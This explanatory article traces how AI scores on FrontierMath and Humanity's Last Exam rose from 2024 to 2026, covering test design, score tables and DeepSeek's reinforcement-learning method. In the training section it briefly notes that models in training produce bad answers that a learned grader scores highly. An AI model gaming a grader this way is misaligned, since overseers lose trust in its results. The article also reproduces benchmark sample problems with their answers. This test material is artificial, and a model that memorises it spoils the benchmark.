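# How AI Scores Rose on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam in 2024 and 2025, and What the Rise Means

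## The two tests and the models that took them

FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) are artificial intelligence benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Researchers use them to score large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. FrontierMath contains only mathematics, while HLE covers more than a hundred subjects, though mathematics makes up 41% of it. The research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released HLE with the data company Scale AI in January 2025. Both groups complained that older tests could no longer distinguish between the strongest models, which already answered more than 90% of questions correctly on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and did as well on the standard collections of mathematics problems.

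The new tests briefly restored the gap. At launch, no model solved more than 2% of FrontierMath, and most models tested on HLE answered fewer than 10% of its questions correctly. Within months, the best scores on both had passed 25%. People disagree about whether the rise came from a new way of training models, from more computation, or from features of the tests that have little to do with research ability. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an answer, who checks it, what a model may use to reach it, and how many tries it gets.

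### FrontierMath

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes several hundred problems that Epoch AI developed with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, Fields medallists and International Mathematical Olympiad question writers. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems, and its models are among those tested. Every problem had to be new and unpublished. A typical one takes a specialist hours, sometimes days. Terence Tao looked at some of the research-level problems and thought that, in the near term, solving them would take either a real expert in the area or a semi-expert, such as a graduate student, working with AI and algebra software. Timothy Gowers had no idea how to solve the ones Epoch AI showed him.

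Those reactions concern the hardest problems in the set. Epoch AI sorts the problems into four tiers, and its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1–3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones that would suit an advanced graduate student. Only Tier 4 consists entirely of research-level mathematics. Epoch AI added it in mid-2025 and wrote part of it at a weekend symposium. According to the invitation, each participant brought a problem built on a technique from their own research, then worked with colleagues in neighbouring fields to make it resistant to the strategies that AI models use. A panel of judges assessed the resulting problems. An expert may need weeks to solve a Tier 4 problem, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

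The first version of the benchmark (v1) had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems and replaced v1 with a corrected version (v2) on 12 June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the new totals as 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and all scores published in 2024 and 2025 are for v1. Twelve problems are public, ten from Tiers 1–3 and two from Tier 4, mainly so that outsiders can see how the test works. Epoch AI normally bases its own scores on the private problems.

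The easiest of the five sample problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* is to count the nonzero solutions of x³y + y³z + z³x = 0, where x, y and z come from a finite field with 5¹⁸ elements and solutions that differ only by scaling count as one. A finite field is a number system with finitely many elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The smallest field related to this one has five elements, the numbers 0 to 4, with arithmetic that wraps round after 4 like the hours on a clock. The field in the problem has about 3.8 trillion elements, which leaves more than 10²⁵ candidate solutions, far too many for a computer to try one by one.

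Epoch AI's solution starts with a computer all the same. A short program counts the solutions over the fields with 5, 25 and 125 elements and finds 6, 26 and 126. Theory supplies the rest. For a smooth curve of this type, the Weil conjectures (theorems by now, despite the name) give the number of solutions over the field with 5ⁿ elements as

5ⁿ + 1 − (α₁ⁿ + α₂ⁿ + … + α₆ⁿ),

where the six α's are fixed complex numbers of absolute value √5. The three small counts are enough to determine all six. At n = 18 each of the six powers equals −5⁹, so the count is 5¹⁸ + 6·5⁹ + 1, or 3,814,708,984,376.

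The same problem shows what the designers meant by protection against guessing. Someone who stopped at the small cases would notice that 6, 26 and 126 all fit the pattern 5ⁿ + 1, submit 5¹⁸ + 1, and be wrong by almost twelve million. Besiroglu and colleagues wanted problems to be "guessproof". Answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, the chance of guessing one correctly without doing the mathematics should be below 1%, and reviewers look specifically for shortcuts. However, a solver does not have to prove anything, so a model that half-remembers the theorem and applies it correctly gets the same credit as one that could justify every step.

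Each FrontierMath question has to end in a single checkable object, because a script can check a number in moments, while a written proof needs a mathematician to read it. Question writers therefore have to adapt research-style questions to fit, sometimes ingeniously. The hardest of the five samples is about prime numbers p for which the powers of 2 take longer to return to 1, in arithmetic that wraps round at p, than the powers of 3 do. The solver has to find the share of such primes, multiply it by ten million and round down, which in effect means getting seven decimal places right. In another sample, the solver has to construct a polynomial of degree 19 with certain properties and give its value at 19, a 25-digit integer.

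The model submits its answer as a short Python function named answer(), which takes no inputs and returns the object, such as an integer or an expression in SymPy, a Python library for exact algebra. For the curve problem, the function could return 5**18 + 6*5**9 + 1, which avoids the risk of miscopying a thirteen-digit number. The function has 30 seconds to run, and a script compares the result with the stored answer. A match earns 1 point, and a wrong or missing answer earns 0. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* notes that there is no partial credit. The models may also run Python while they work, so the scores measure mathematical ability with a computer rather than with pen and paper.

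### Humanity's Last Exam

HLE's organisers put out an open call for questions. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, report nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. A $500,000 prize pool helped to attract them, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and everyone with a question in the final set could become a co-author of the paper. Each question had to be original, precise and hard to look up, and contributors had to supply a short answer and a detailed solution. The organisers excluded open-ended questions and matters of opinion.

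The questions in Humanity's Last Exam are an odd mixture. One requires knowing how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports, and another requires translating a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone. Some problems in category theory and graph theory would fit in FrontierMath, and the instructions to reviewers allowed a handful of questions on film and television trivia. Some questions therefore require a long derivation and others a single obscure fact, and this difference matters once models can search the web.

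Before any human reviewer saw a question, the submission system tested it on leading 2024 models. These were GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass with one correct answer, to allow for luck. (The paper's main text gives a slightly different rule for multiple choice, that the models on average had to do worse than random guessing.) Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. The low launch scores are therefore partly a result of the design, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge. The scores are above zero because a model can get a question wrong on one run and right on the next.

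In the first round, reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields gave each question one to three reviews, mainly to help the contributor improve it. They did not have to verify solutions that would take them more than five minutes. In the second round, the organisers and a group of trained reviewers chose the questions to keep. The two organisations and their contributors also published a version of the paper in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). It reports that about 6,000 candidate questions remained after the expert reviews and that 2,500 of them became the public exam.

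The organisers also held back a private set of questions to catch overfitting, where a model has in some way learned the public questions themselves rather than the subjects behind them. Such a model would do noticeably worse on the private questions than on the public ones. The organisers made a second private set from submissions that came in after the release. Most of the exam's questions are public, whereas FrontierMath keeps all but a dozen of its problems private.

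About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, with five or more options each. The rest require a short exact answer, and around 14% of all questions include an image. The multiple-choice questions make HLE easier to guess at than FrontierMath. Blind guessing would, on average, get up to a fifth of them right, which is worth nearly 5% of the whole exam. GPT-4o scored 2.7% at launch. Because guessing alone can add a few points, Phan and colleagues are right to warn against reading much into small changes near zero.

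People and models can write the same short answer in many ways, which makes marking harder. FrontierMath's Python functions avoid this problem, but HLE relies on another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to mark responses. It receives the question, the response and the reference answer. Its instructions are to pick out the response's final answer and decide only whether it matches the reference, allowing a small margin for numerical problems, without attempting the problem itself. This can still take some skill. In the example that comes with the instructions, the marker has to use a trigonometric identity to see that two different-looking fractions are equal. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that HLE marks each answer right or wrong and gives no credit for "I don't know", so an unsure model loses no marks by guessing. The organisers also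 ask each model how confident it is, and report separately how far its confidence differs from its accuracy.

### How the models work, and how testers run them

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers build it in stages. In *pre-training*, they gradually adjust the model's internal parameters until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Given "the capital of France is", for example, it learns to assign a high probability to "Paris". A *base model* is a model that has not yet been trained to reason at length. One example is DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1. Some comparisons instead use an ordinary chat model as the base model, which makes them slightly less clear because a chat model has already been trained further to follow instructions.

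A *chain of thought* is the working that a model writes out before its final answer. For the curve problem, it might give the three small counts, then the formula with the six α's, then the total. Many chat models will write a short chain on request. A *reasoning model* has gone through a further stage, reasoning training, that makes long chains productive. During this stage, the model repeatedly attempts problems with checkable answers, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes the chains that end in a correct answer more likely. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, but GPT-4o is not. HLE's filter therefore already included some early reasoning models.

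Reasoning models cost more to run because they generate many tokens before they answer. The computation used to answer a question, as opposed to training the model, is called *inference compute*, and testers usually measure it in tokens. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised its token budget for each problem tenfold because more and more models were running into the limit, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

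Enforcing such a limit is one job of the *scaffold*, the program around the model that gives it instructions, passes its requests to other software and decides when to stop. The instructions in Epoch AI's scaffold for FrontierMath allow the model to think out loud, run Python code and submit one answer. They also include advice, such as to make a plan first, summarise progress now and then, and check the answer before submitting. Once a conversation reaches 660,000 tokens, the model has to submit in its next message. At one million tokens, the conversation ends whether or not the model has submitted an answer. Both the model's output and the text it receives count towards the total.

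The *tools* are whatever the scaffold lets the model use. Epoch AI's standard set-up offers Python with a few mathematical libraries, and each piece of code may run for up to 30 seconds. Nothing carries over from one piece to the next, so the model has to split a long search into parts that each finish within the limit. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy by hand on Tier 4, through the companies' web apps, the models had web search as well as code. The launch evaluation of HLE used only a prompt asking for an explanation, an answer and a confidence figure, followed by the question.

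Testers also have to decide how many attempts to allow. *Pass@1* is the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt, so a model that gets 29 of 290 problems right in one run has a pass@1 of 10%. *Pass@N* is the share that it solves at least once in N attempts; if eight runs together produce a correct answer to 87 of the 290, pass@8 is 30%. The gap between the two depends on whether the model solves the same problems in each run. If a model with a pass@1 of 10% solves only the same tenth of the problems every time, its pass@8 is still 10%. If it instead has a 10% chance on every problem and the attempts are independent, its pass@8 is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. Pass@N is also generous because it gives credit for one right answer among N without requiring the model to identify which one it is.

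Explaining why the scores rose requires distinguishing method from scale. *Method* means a change in how a model is trained or run, such as the introduction of reasoning training or access to Python for a model that previously had only text. *Scale* means more of the same computation, such as a larger pre-training run, more steps of the same reasoning training, a higher token limit or more attempts per problem. Reasoning models can involve both. o1 writes much longer answers than GPT-4o because of a new training method, but the longer answers also use more computation, so both could contribute to a higher score. Comparing the same base model with and without reasoning training, on an equal token budget, isolates the effect of the method, and running one reasoning model on two different budgets isolates the effect of inference scale. Published launch scores rarely allow either comparison,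 because a new model usually arrives with new training, a bigger budget and better tools together.

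## The record of scores from 2024 to 2026

The widely reported scores from 2024 and 2025 came from several testers, who used different versions of the two tests and gave the models different tools. Companies choose their own settings when they announce a new model, while Epoch AI tests most models with one standard set-up. The tables below list these details next to each score, with a dash where a detail is missing.

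### FrontierMath

The scores are for v1 unless the table lists them as v2. Epoch AI's own runs from April 2025 onwards cover the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 or the 48 private problems in Tier 4.

| Date | Model | Score | Who ran the test | Set | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | Best model at launch | at most 2% | Epoch AI | Launch problems | Python |
| Dec 2024 | o3, before release | 25.2% | OpenAI | 180 problems | — |
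| Apr 2025 | o3, as released | about 10% | Epoch AI | Tiers 1–3 | Python |
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 | 25% to 29% | Epoch AI | Tiers 1–3 | Python |
| Oct 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | 27% | OpenAI, graded by Epoch AI | Tiers 1–3 | Web search |
| Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 31.0% | OpenAI | Tiers 1–3 | — |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | Epoch AI | Tiers 1–3 | Python |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 40.3% | OpenAI | Tiers 1–3 | — |
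| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | Epoch AI | Tiers 1–3 | — |
| Jul 2025 | Best model at launch | about 5% | Epoch AI | Tier 4 | Python |
| Jul 2025 | Grok 4 | 2% | Epoch AI | Tier 4 | Python |
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Epoch AI | Tier 4 | Code and web search; Python only in a second run |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | Epoch AI | Tier 4 | Python |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 14.6% | OpenAI | Tier 4 | — |
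| Jan 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Epoch AI, by hand | Tier 4 | — |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Epoch AI | Tier 4 | — |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% | OpenAI | Tier 4 (v2) | — |

On 20 December 2024, six weeks after Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, OpenAI presented its new reasoning model, o3, with a score of 25.2%, when no earlier model had solved more than 2% of the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said during the livestream that o3 got over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning an unusually large amount of inference compute. Epoch AI took no part in the run. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported the result accurately, but said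 Epoch AI could not vouch for it before testing the model itself, The Decoder also reported.

That test came in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 to the public. Epoch AI published its result, about 10%, on 18 April. The two figures are compatible because the model version, set-up and problem set all differed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* noted that OpenAI's newer models already outperformed o3, so 10% was not necessarily the best score any model could get that month.

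By the following autumn, Epoch AI had measured scores as high as OpenAI's December figure. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 25% at its medium reasoning setting and 27% at its high one. When Epoch AI allowed ten times as many tokens, the medium setting scored 29%, or 85 problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also scored 29%, in a single run that Epoch AI evaluated by hand. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web, solved 27% in a single attempt. For scores in this range on 290 problems, the standard error is two to three percentage points, so these results are weak evidence for ranking the systems.

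Gemini 3 Pro then reached 38% in November. Epoch AI had trouble with the developer API, the online service that outside testers use to send questions to a model. Requests for ten of the 290 problems still failed after at least ten retries each, and Epoch AI marked those problems as wrong. This lowered the score by at most 3.4 points, and probably by closer to one, because the model solved fewer than half of the other problems.

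OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. Its Thinking version solved 40.3% of Tiers 1–3 in the company's own test, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 with cutting-edge math capabilities* (2025). It is hard to say whether GPT-5.2 Thinking or Gemini 3 Pro was the best model that month, because their scores on Tiers 1–3 differ by about two points and Epoch AI puts the standard error of the Gemini score alone at three. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports 14.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking on Tier 4 (seven problems), below Gemini 3 Pro's 19% (nine problems). This lead is also uncertain, because in January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems and gave several GPT-5.2 settings credit for one or both.

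Scores on Tier 4 started low, as they had on the original problems. The best was about 5% when Epoch AI released the tier in July 2025. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that models had solved only three of the problems across all runs up to then, and that their solutions relied on correct assumptions they had not properly justified. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, scored 2%, or one problem out of 48. Eight of its attempts ran into API errors, so the score is weak evidence of the model's ability.

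In October GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13%. Epoch AI tested it once in the ChatGPT web app and once on its own scaffold. It got the same score both times but did not solve exactly the same problems. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved five. GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record to 15 problems (31%) in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. A few months later GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on Tier 4 and 50% on Tiers 1–3, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

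Epoch AI also counts the Tier 4 problems that at least one model has ever solved. The count was 9 in October 2025, 17 after the GPT-5.2 Pro run and 20 after the GPT-5.4 runs. It can only go up, and it grows with the number of runs as well as the models' ability, so it is not a score.

The tests differed in independence in ways that the column on who ran them doesn't show. OpenAI ran ChatGPT Agent itself and sent the results to Epoch AI for grading. It also donated the API credits for the GPT-5 experiments and gave Epoch AI access to GPT-5.4 before release. xAI paid for the Grok 4 evaluation, though Epoch AI signed no non-disclosure agreement and says it publishes all results regardless of performance. Grok 4's score of 2% suggests that the payment did not lead to a favorable result. Epoch AI still controlled the grading in each case, which is the main difference between these scores and those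 in launch announcements.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The main caution in comparing HLE scores is that they do not all cover the same questions. Some models cannot process images, so their scores cover only the text questions. The number of questions also fell after the exam's first release.

| Date | Model | Score | Who ran the test | Set | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7% | HLE's organisers | Full exam | None |
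| Early 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | HLE's organisers | Full exam | None |
| Early 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5% | HLE's organisers | Text only | None |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini (high) | 13.4% | HLE's organisers | Text only | None |
| Feb 2025 | Deep Research | 26.6% | OpenAI | First release, over 3,000 questions | Web research |
| Jul 2025 | Grok 4 | about 25.4% | — | — | — |
| Feb 2026 | Top model on the public leaderboard | about 38% | — | — | — |
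| Oct 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | Artificial Analysis | HLE-Diamond, 1,000 questions | — |
| Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | Anthropic | — | Yes |

In the original paper by Phan and colleagues, the best score on the full exam was o1's 8.0%. The other chat and reasoning models tested on all the questions scored between 2.7% and 6.6%. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were tested only on the text questions, which number 2,158 according to *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning by language models. Even if o3-mini had got every image question wrong, its 13.4% on the text questions would have become about 11.6% on the full exam, still higher than o1's score. Part of this lead may come from the organisers' difficulty filter, which included o1 but not o3-mini and so put o1 at a disadvantage.

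OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that runs on o3 and spends five to 30 minutes gathering and combining information, then scored 26.6%. McKenna (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s deep research can complete 26% of Humanity’s Last Exam* that the previous leaders, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, had scored roughly 9%. OpenAI said the largest gains were in chemistry, the humanities and social sciences, and mathematics. The exam still had more than 3,000 questions at this point. But o1's score changed by only about a point between that version and the final 2,500 questions, so the change of version probably explains little of the gap.

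The figure for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is second-hand. *ReThinker* gives it as about 25.4% in a passage describing the text-only questions, so it may not be a full-exam score or comparable with Deep Research's. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper that introduces a different reasoning test, cites HLE's public leaderboard for a top accuracy of about 38% in February 2026.

Judging by the leaderboard, where the top score was 38%, early forecasts for HLE were too optimistic. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. After the Deep Research result, Frank Downing, a research director at the investment firm ARK Invest, went further and wrote that models could saturate the exam within 12 months, as McKenna reported. A test is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better.

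### Where the two tests stand now

On 12 September 2026, 量子位 reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved the last FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI counts a problem as solved if any model has solved it on any occasion, and Astra scored a little below 100%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the score as 98%, and 量子位 gives it as 97.6%. Tier 4 has 41 private problems in v2, so 97.6% is consistent with solving 40 of them. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to Pantone's own. GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 83.0% on v2, and Claude Fable 5 about 90%.

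Tiers 1–3 also have little left to measure, since the leading scores on v2 of that set were above 90% by autumn 2026. Epoch AI has added two harder collections to the FrontierMath project. One consists of problems that mathematicians have not solved. The other takes open questions associated with Paul Erdős and requires a complete proof that a computer can check, so answers no longer have to fit in a Python function. Astra solved two of the 68 Erdős problems in September, 量子位 reported.

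HLE scores still have some room to rise. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 74.2% with tools. How much higher a model can score depends partly on how many of the reference answers are right. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, reported a score of 68% on it for Claude Opus 5.5 in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026). Because the questions differ, HLE-Diamond scores are not a continuation of the older HLE series.

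### Sudden steps and steady climbs

Two early rises were sudden. The best FrontierMath score went from 2% to 25.2% in the six weeks to 20 December 2024, and the best HLE score went from roughly 9% on the full exam to 26.6% in February 2025. Both higher figures are OpenAI's own, and both come from the same model, since o3 achieved the first and Deep Research, which runs on o3, achieved the second. The conditions were also generous, with a great deal of inference compute for FrontierMath and web research for HLE. The two rises show what one company could get out of one model, under favourable settings, within about two months, so they are not independent signs of a leap across the field.

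Epoch AI's own measurements on Tiers 1–3 show no jump of that size. Scores rose from at most 2% at launch to about 10% for the released o3, then 25% to 29% for GPT-5, 38% for Gemini 3 Pro and 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro. By these measurements, GPT-5 reached 25% but o3 did not. The rise was still fast, since even the lower figure for o3 was about five times the launch maximum after only five months.

OpenAI's figures for the same benchmark follow a different pattern. After o3's 25.2% in December 2024, the next figure in the table is GPT-5.1 Thinking's 31.0% in November 2025, a gain of only six points in eleven months. GPT-5.2 Thinking added another nine points four weeks later. The slow stretch may be due more to how OpenAI tested o3 than to the later models, since it used fewer problems for that run and gave o3 so much computation. A chart of record scores that mixed the two series would jump to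 25.2% in December 2024 and then stay nearly flat until the 29% results of autumn 2025. It would omit the released o3's 10%.

On Tier 4, Epoch AI's tests on v1 show a steady rise from about 5% to 38% in less than a year, with each record in the table three to six problems higher than the last. Both the models and the test changed between the 38% and 98% scores, as Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven in June 2026. The 98% is also OpenAI's own figure, but Epoch AI's judgment that the tier is saturated supports it, whereas Epoch AI's findings did not support OpenAI's figure for o3 in 2024.

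A year after Deep Research, the top score on the HLE leaderboard was only about 11 points higher. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, nearly twice the leaderboard figure from nine months earlier, but Anthropic ran that test itself and allowed tools, so the two scores may not be comparable. The best independent evidence of a large rise in 2026 is the HLE-Diamond result, in which a model answered about two-thirds of the refined questions correctly. A newer Anthropic model has since overtaken that model.

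## The case that a new training method caused the rise

The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and scores on both tests rose sharply over the following year. One view is that reasoning training, the new method behind these models, caused the rise. Developers had made pre-training runs larger and larger, but the resulting models still scored close to zero on questions this hard. Scores climbed after developers added reasoning training, which cost very little compared with pre-training.

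Neither test existed before November 2024, so there is no long record showing whether scores stayed flat as pre-training runs grew. The best evidence that scale alone had done little comes from comparing the models available at the time. On HLE's text questions, Phan and colleagues found that the chat models scored 2.3% (GPT-4o), 3.2% (xAI's Grok 2), 4.3% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 4.6% (Gemini 1.5 Pro). The four reasoning models all scored higher, at 6.6% (Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking), 7.8% (o1), 8.5% (DeepSeek-R1) and 13.4% (o3-mini). HLE's difficulty filter lowered the scores of three of the chat models, but it also lowered o1's, and Grok 2, which was not used in the filter, scored in the same range as the other chat models.

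The results by subject only partly fit this explanation. Reasoning training relies on answers that a program can check, so it should help most in subjects like mathematics and physics. o3-mini answered 18.6% of the mathematics questions and 15.3% of the physics questions correctly, but only 5.2% of those in the humanities, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better. DeepSeek-R1, however, scored slightly higher in the humanities (10.4%) than in mathematics (9.1%), although the humanities category is small enough for a handful of questions to make that difference.

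On FrontierMath, o1 solved almost no problems, so some reasoning training was not enough to score well. But size was also a poor guide to performance on this benchmark. TechRepublic reported that in Epoch AI's spring 2025 results, the small model o4-mini came first with 15% to 19%, and o3-mini finished ahead of the full o3.

### How reasoning training works

DeepSeek published its training method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes two models built on the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. One of them, R1-Zero, was trained only with reinforcement learning after the base stage, so it shows the effect of that method most clearly.

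Each training question had a known answer. DeepSeek used a short template to tell the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer, but gave no advice on how to reason. The model attempted each question 16 times, and the attempts differed because it picked each token partly at random. DeepSeek limited each attempt to 32,768 tokens at first and doubled the limit late in training.

A program then marks the attempts. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the stored one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. An attempt gets one reward for a correct answer and another, with equal weight, for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places, but none for the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek used fixed rules instead of a second neural network to mark attempts because models in training tend to produce bad answers that such a network scores highly.

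The training algorithm does not use the raw reward. It uses the *advantage*, which compares an attempt with the other attempts at the same question. For attempt i in a group of G,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that all 16 attempts follow the format, and that 4 of them are correct and earn 1 point while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is about +3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing about how to solve the question.

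Next, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Let ρᵢ be the probability of attempt i under the adjusted model, divided by its probability under the model that produced it. The algorithm maximises the average, over the group, of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD.

The clip function keeps ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which removes any benefit from making a successful attempt more than 1 + ε times as likely in one round of updates. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. DeepSeek set β at only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could change a great deal over the run.

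The process then repeats with new questions. Each step used 32 questions and a total of 512 attempts. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts.

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero during training on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. The model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the final figure to 86.7%. The model's responses also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. This training included no worked examples of a model checking its own steps, although the base model's training data contained plenty of written-out reasoning from the web.

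Some of the AIME gain came from longer answers, since accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the token limit. Memorisation may also have contributed, because the 2024 problems were public before the base model's training data ended in July 2024. DeepSeek removed texts that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but acknowledges that this would miss paraphrases. But memorisation is unlikely to explain much, because the finished R1 solved 75% of the problems in AIME 2025, which took place after its training.

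R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this in R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. It then had the model generate solutions, kept about 600,000 that were correct and readable, added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and trained the base model on the whole collection. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. R1 reached 79.8% on AIME 2024, two points more than R1-Zero, so the simple loop had already produced nearly all of the gain in mathematics.

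The process was cheap. DeepSeek reports using 147,000 chip-hours to train R1-Zero and R1 and to create the data used between them, which would cost $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. These figures exclude the pre-training of the base model and earlier trials on smaller models. Epoch AI estimated a higher cost for R1's reinforcement learning, around $1 million, but even that is far less than the tens of millions of dollars that leading companies often spend on pre-training a single model.

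Extra tokens seem to help a model much more if it has learned to use them, so length alone probably doesn't explain why reasoning models do better. *DeepSeek-R1* gives some evidence for this from 366 problems set in competitions in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% of them with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. When Guo, Yang and colleagues took the majority answer from 16 GPT-4o attempts per problem, GPT-4o used more tokens than R1 and hardly improved. Epoch AI likewise notes that asking an ordinary chat model to think for longer soon stops helping. But majority voting is a crude way to use more tokens, since no attempt can build on another, and GPT-4o differs from R1 in more than its reasoning training.

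### Larger models without the method

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the nearest thing to a test of scale without reasoning training. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) describes it as the company's largest model at the time. It used ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, according to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. Its price also suggests a very large model. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for input as it did for GPT-4o, and 10 times as much for output, according to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with an older kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers people prefer. According to *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, it did not train the model to reason through a chain of thought.

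GPT-4.5 scored 5.4% on HLE, according to Codesota's *GPT-4.5 Preview*, which credits the figure to Scale AI's leaderboard. (DeepBenchmark's *GPT-4.5* gives 6.4%.) That is twice GPT-4o's score on the full exam, but well below o1's 8.0%. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini scored higher still, and comparing GPT-4.5 with them is fairer because none of the three was used to filter the questions by difficulty. The scores for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini cover only the text questions, but this probably matters little, since GPT-4o and o1 scored within half a point of their full-exam results on those questions. On the leaderboard, Phan and colleagues give a margin of about 0.9 points either way for scores near 5.4%, so chance is unlikely to explain why GPT-4.5 scored below o1, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

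The FrontierMath results that TechRepublic listed that spring do not include GPT-4.5, but AIME scores give some idea of how it compared in mathematics. Helicone's *GPT 4.5 Released* reports AIME 2024 scores of 9.3% for GPT-4o, 36.7% for GPT-4.5 and 87.3% for o3-mini. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same models scored 53.6%, 71.4% and 79.7%. GPT-4.5's score was about a third of the way from GPT-4o's to o3-mini's in mathematics, and about two-thirds of the way in science, where knowledge matters more.

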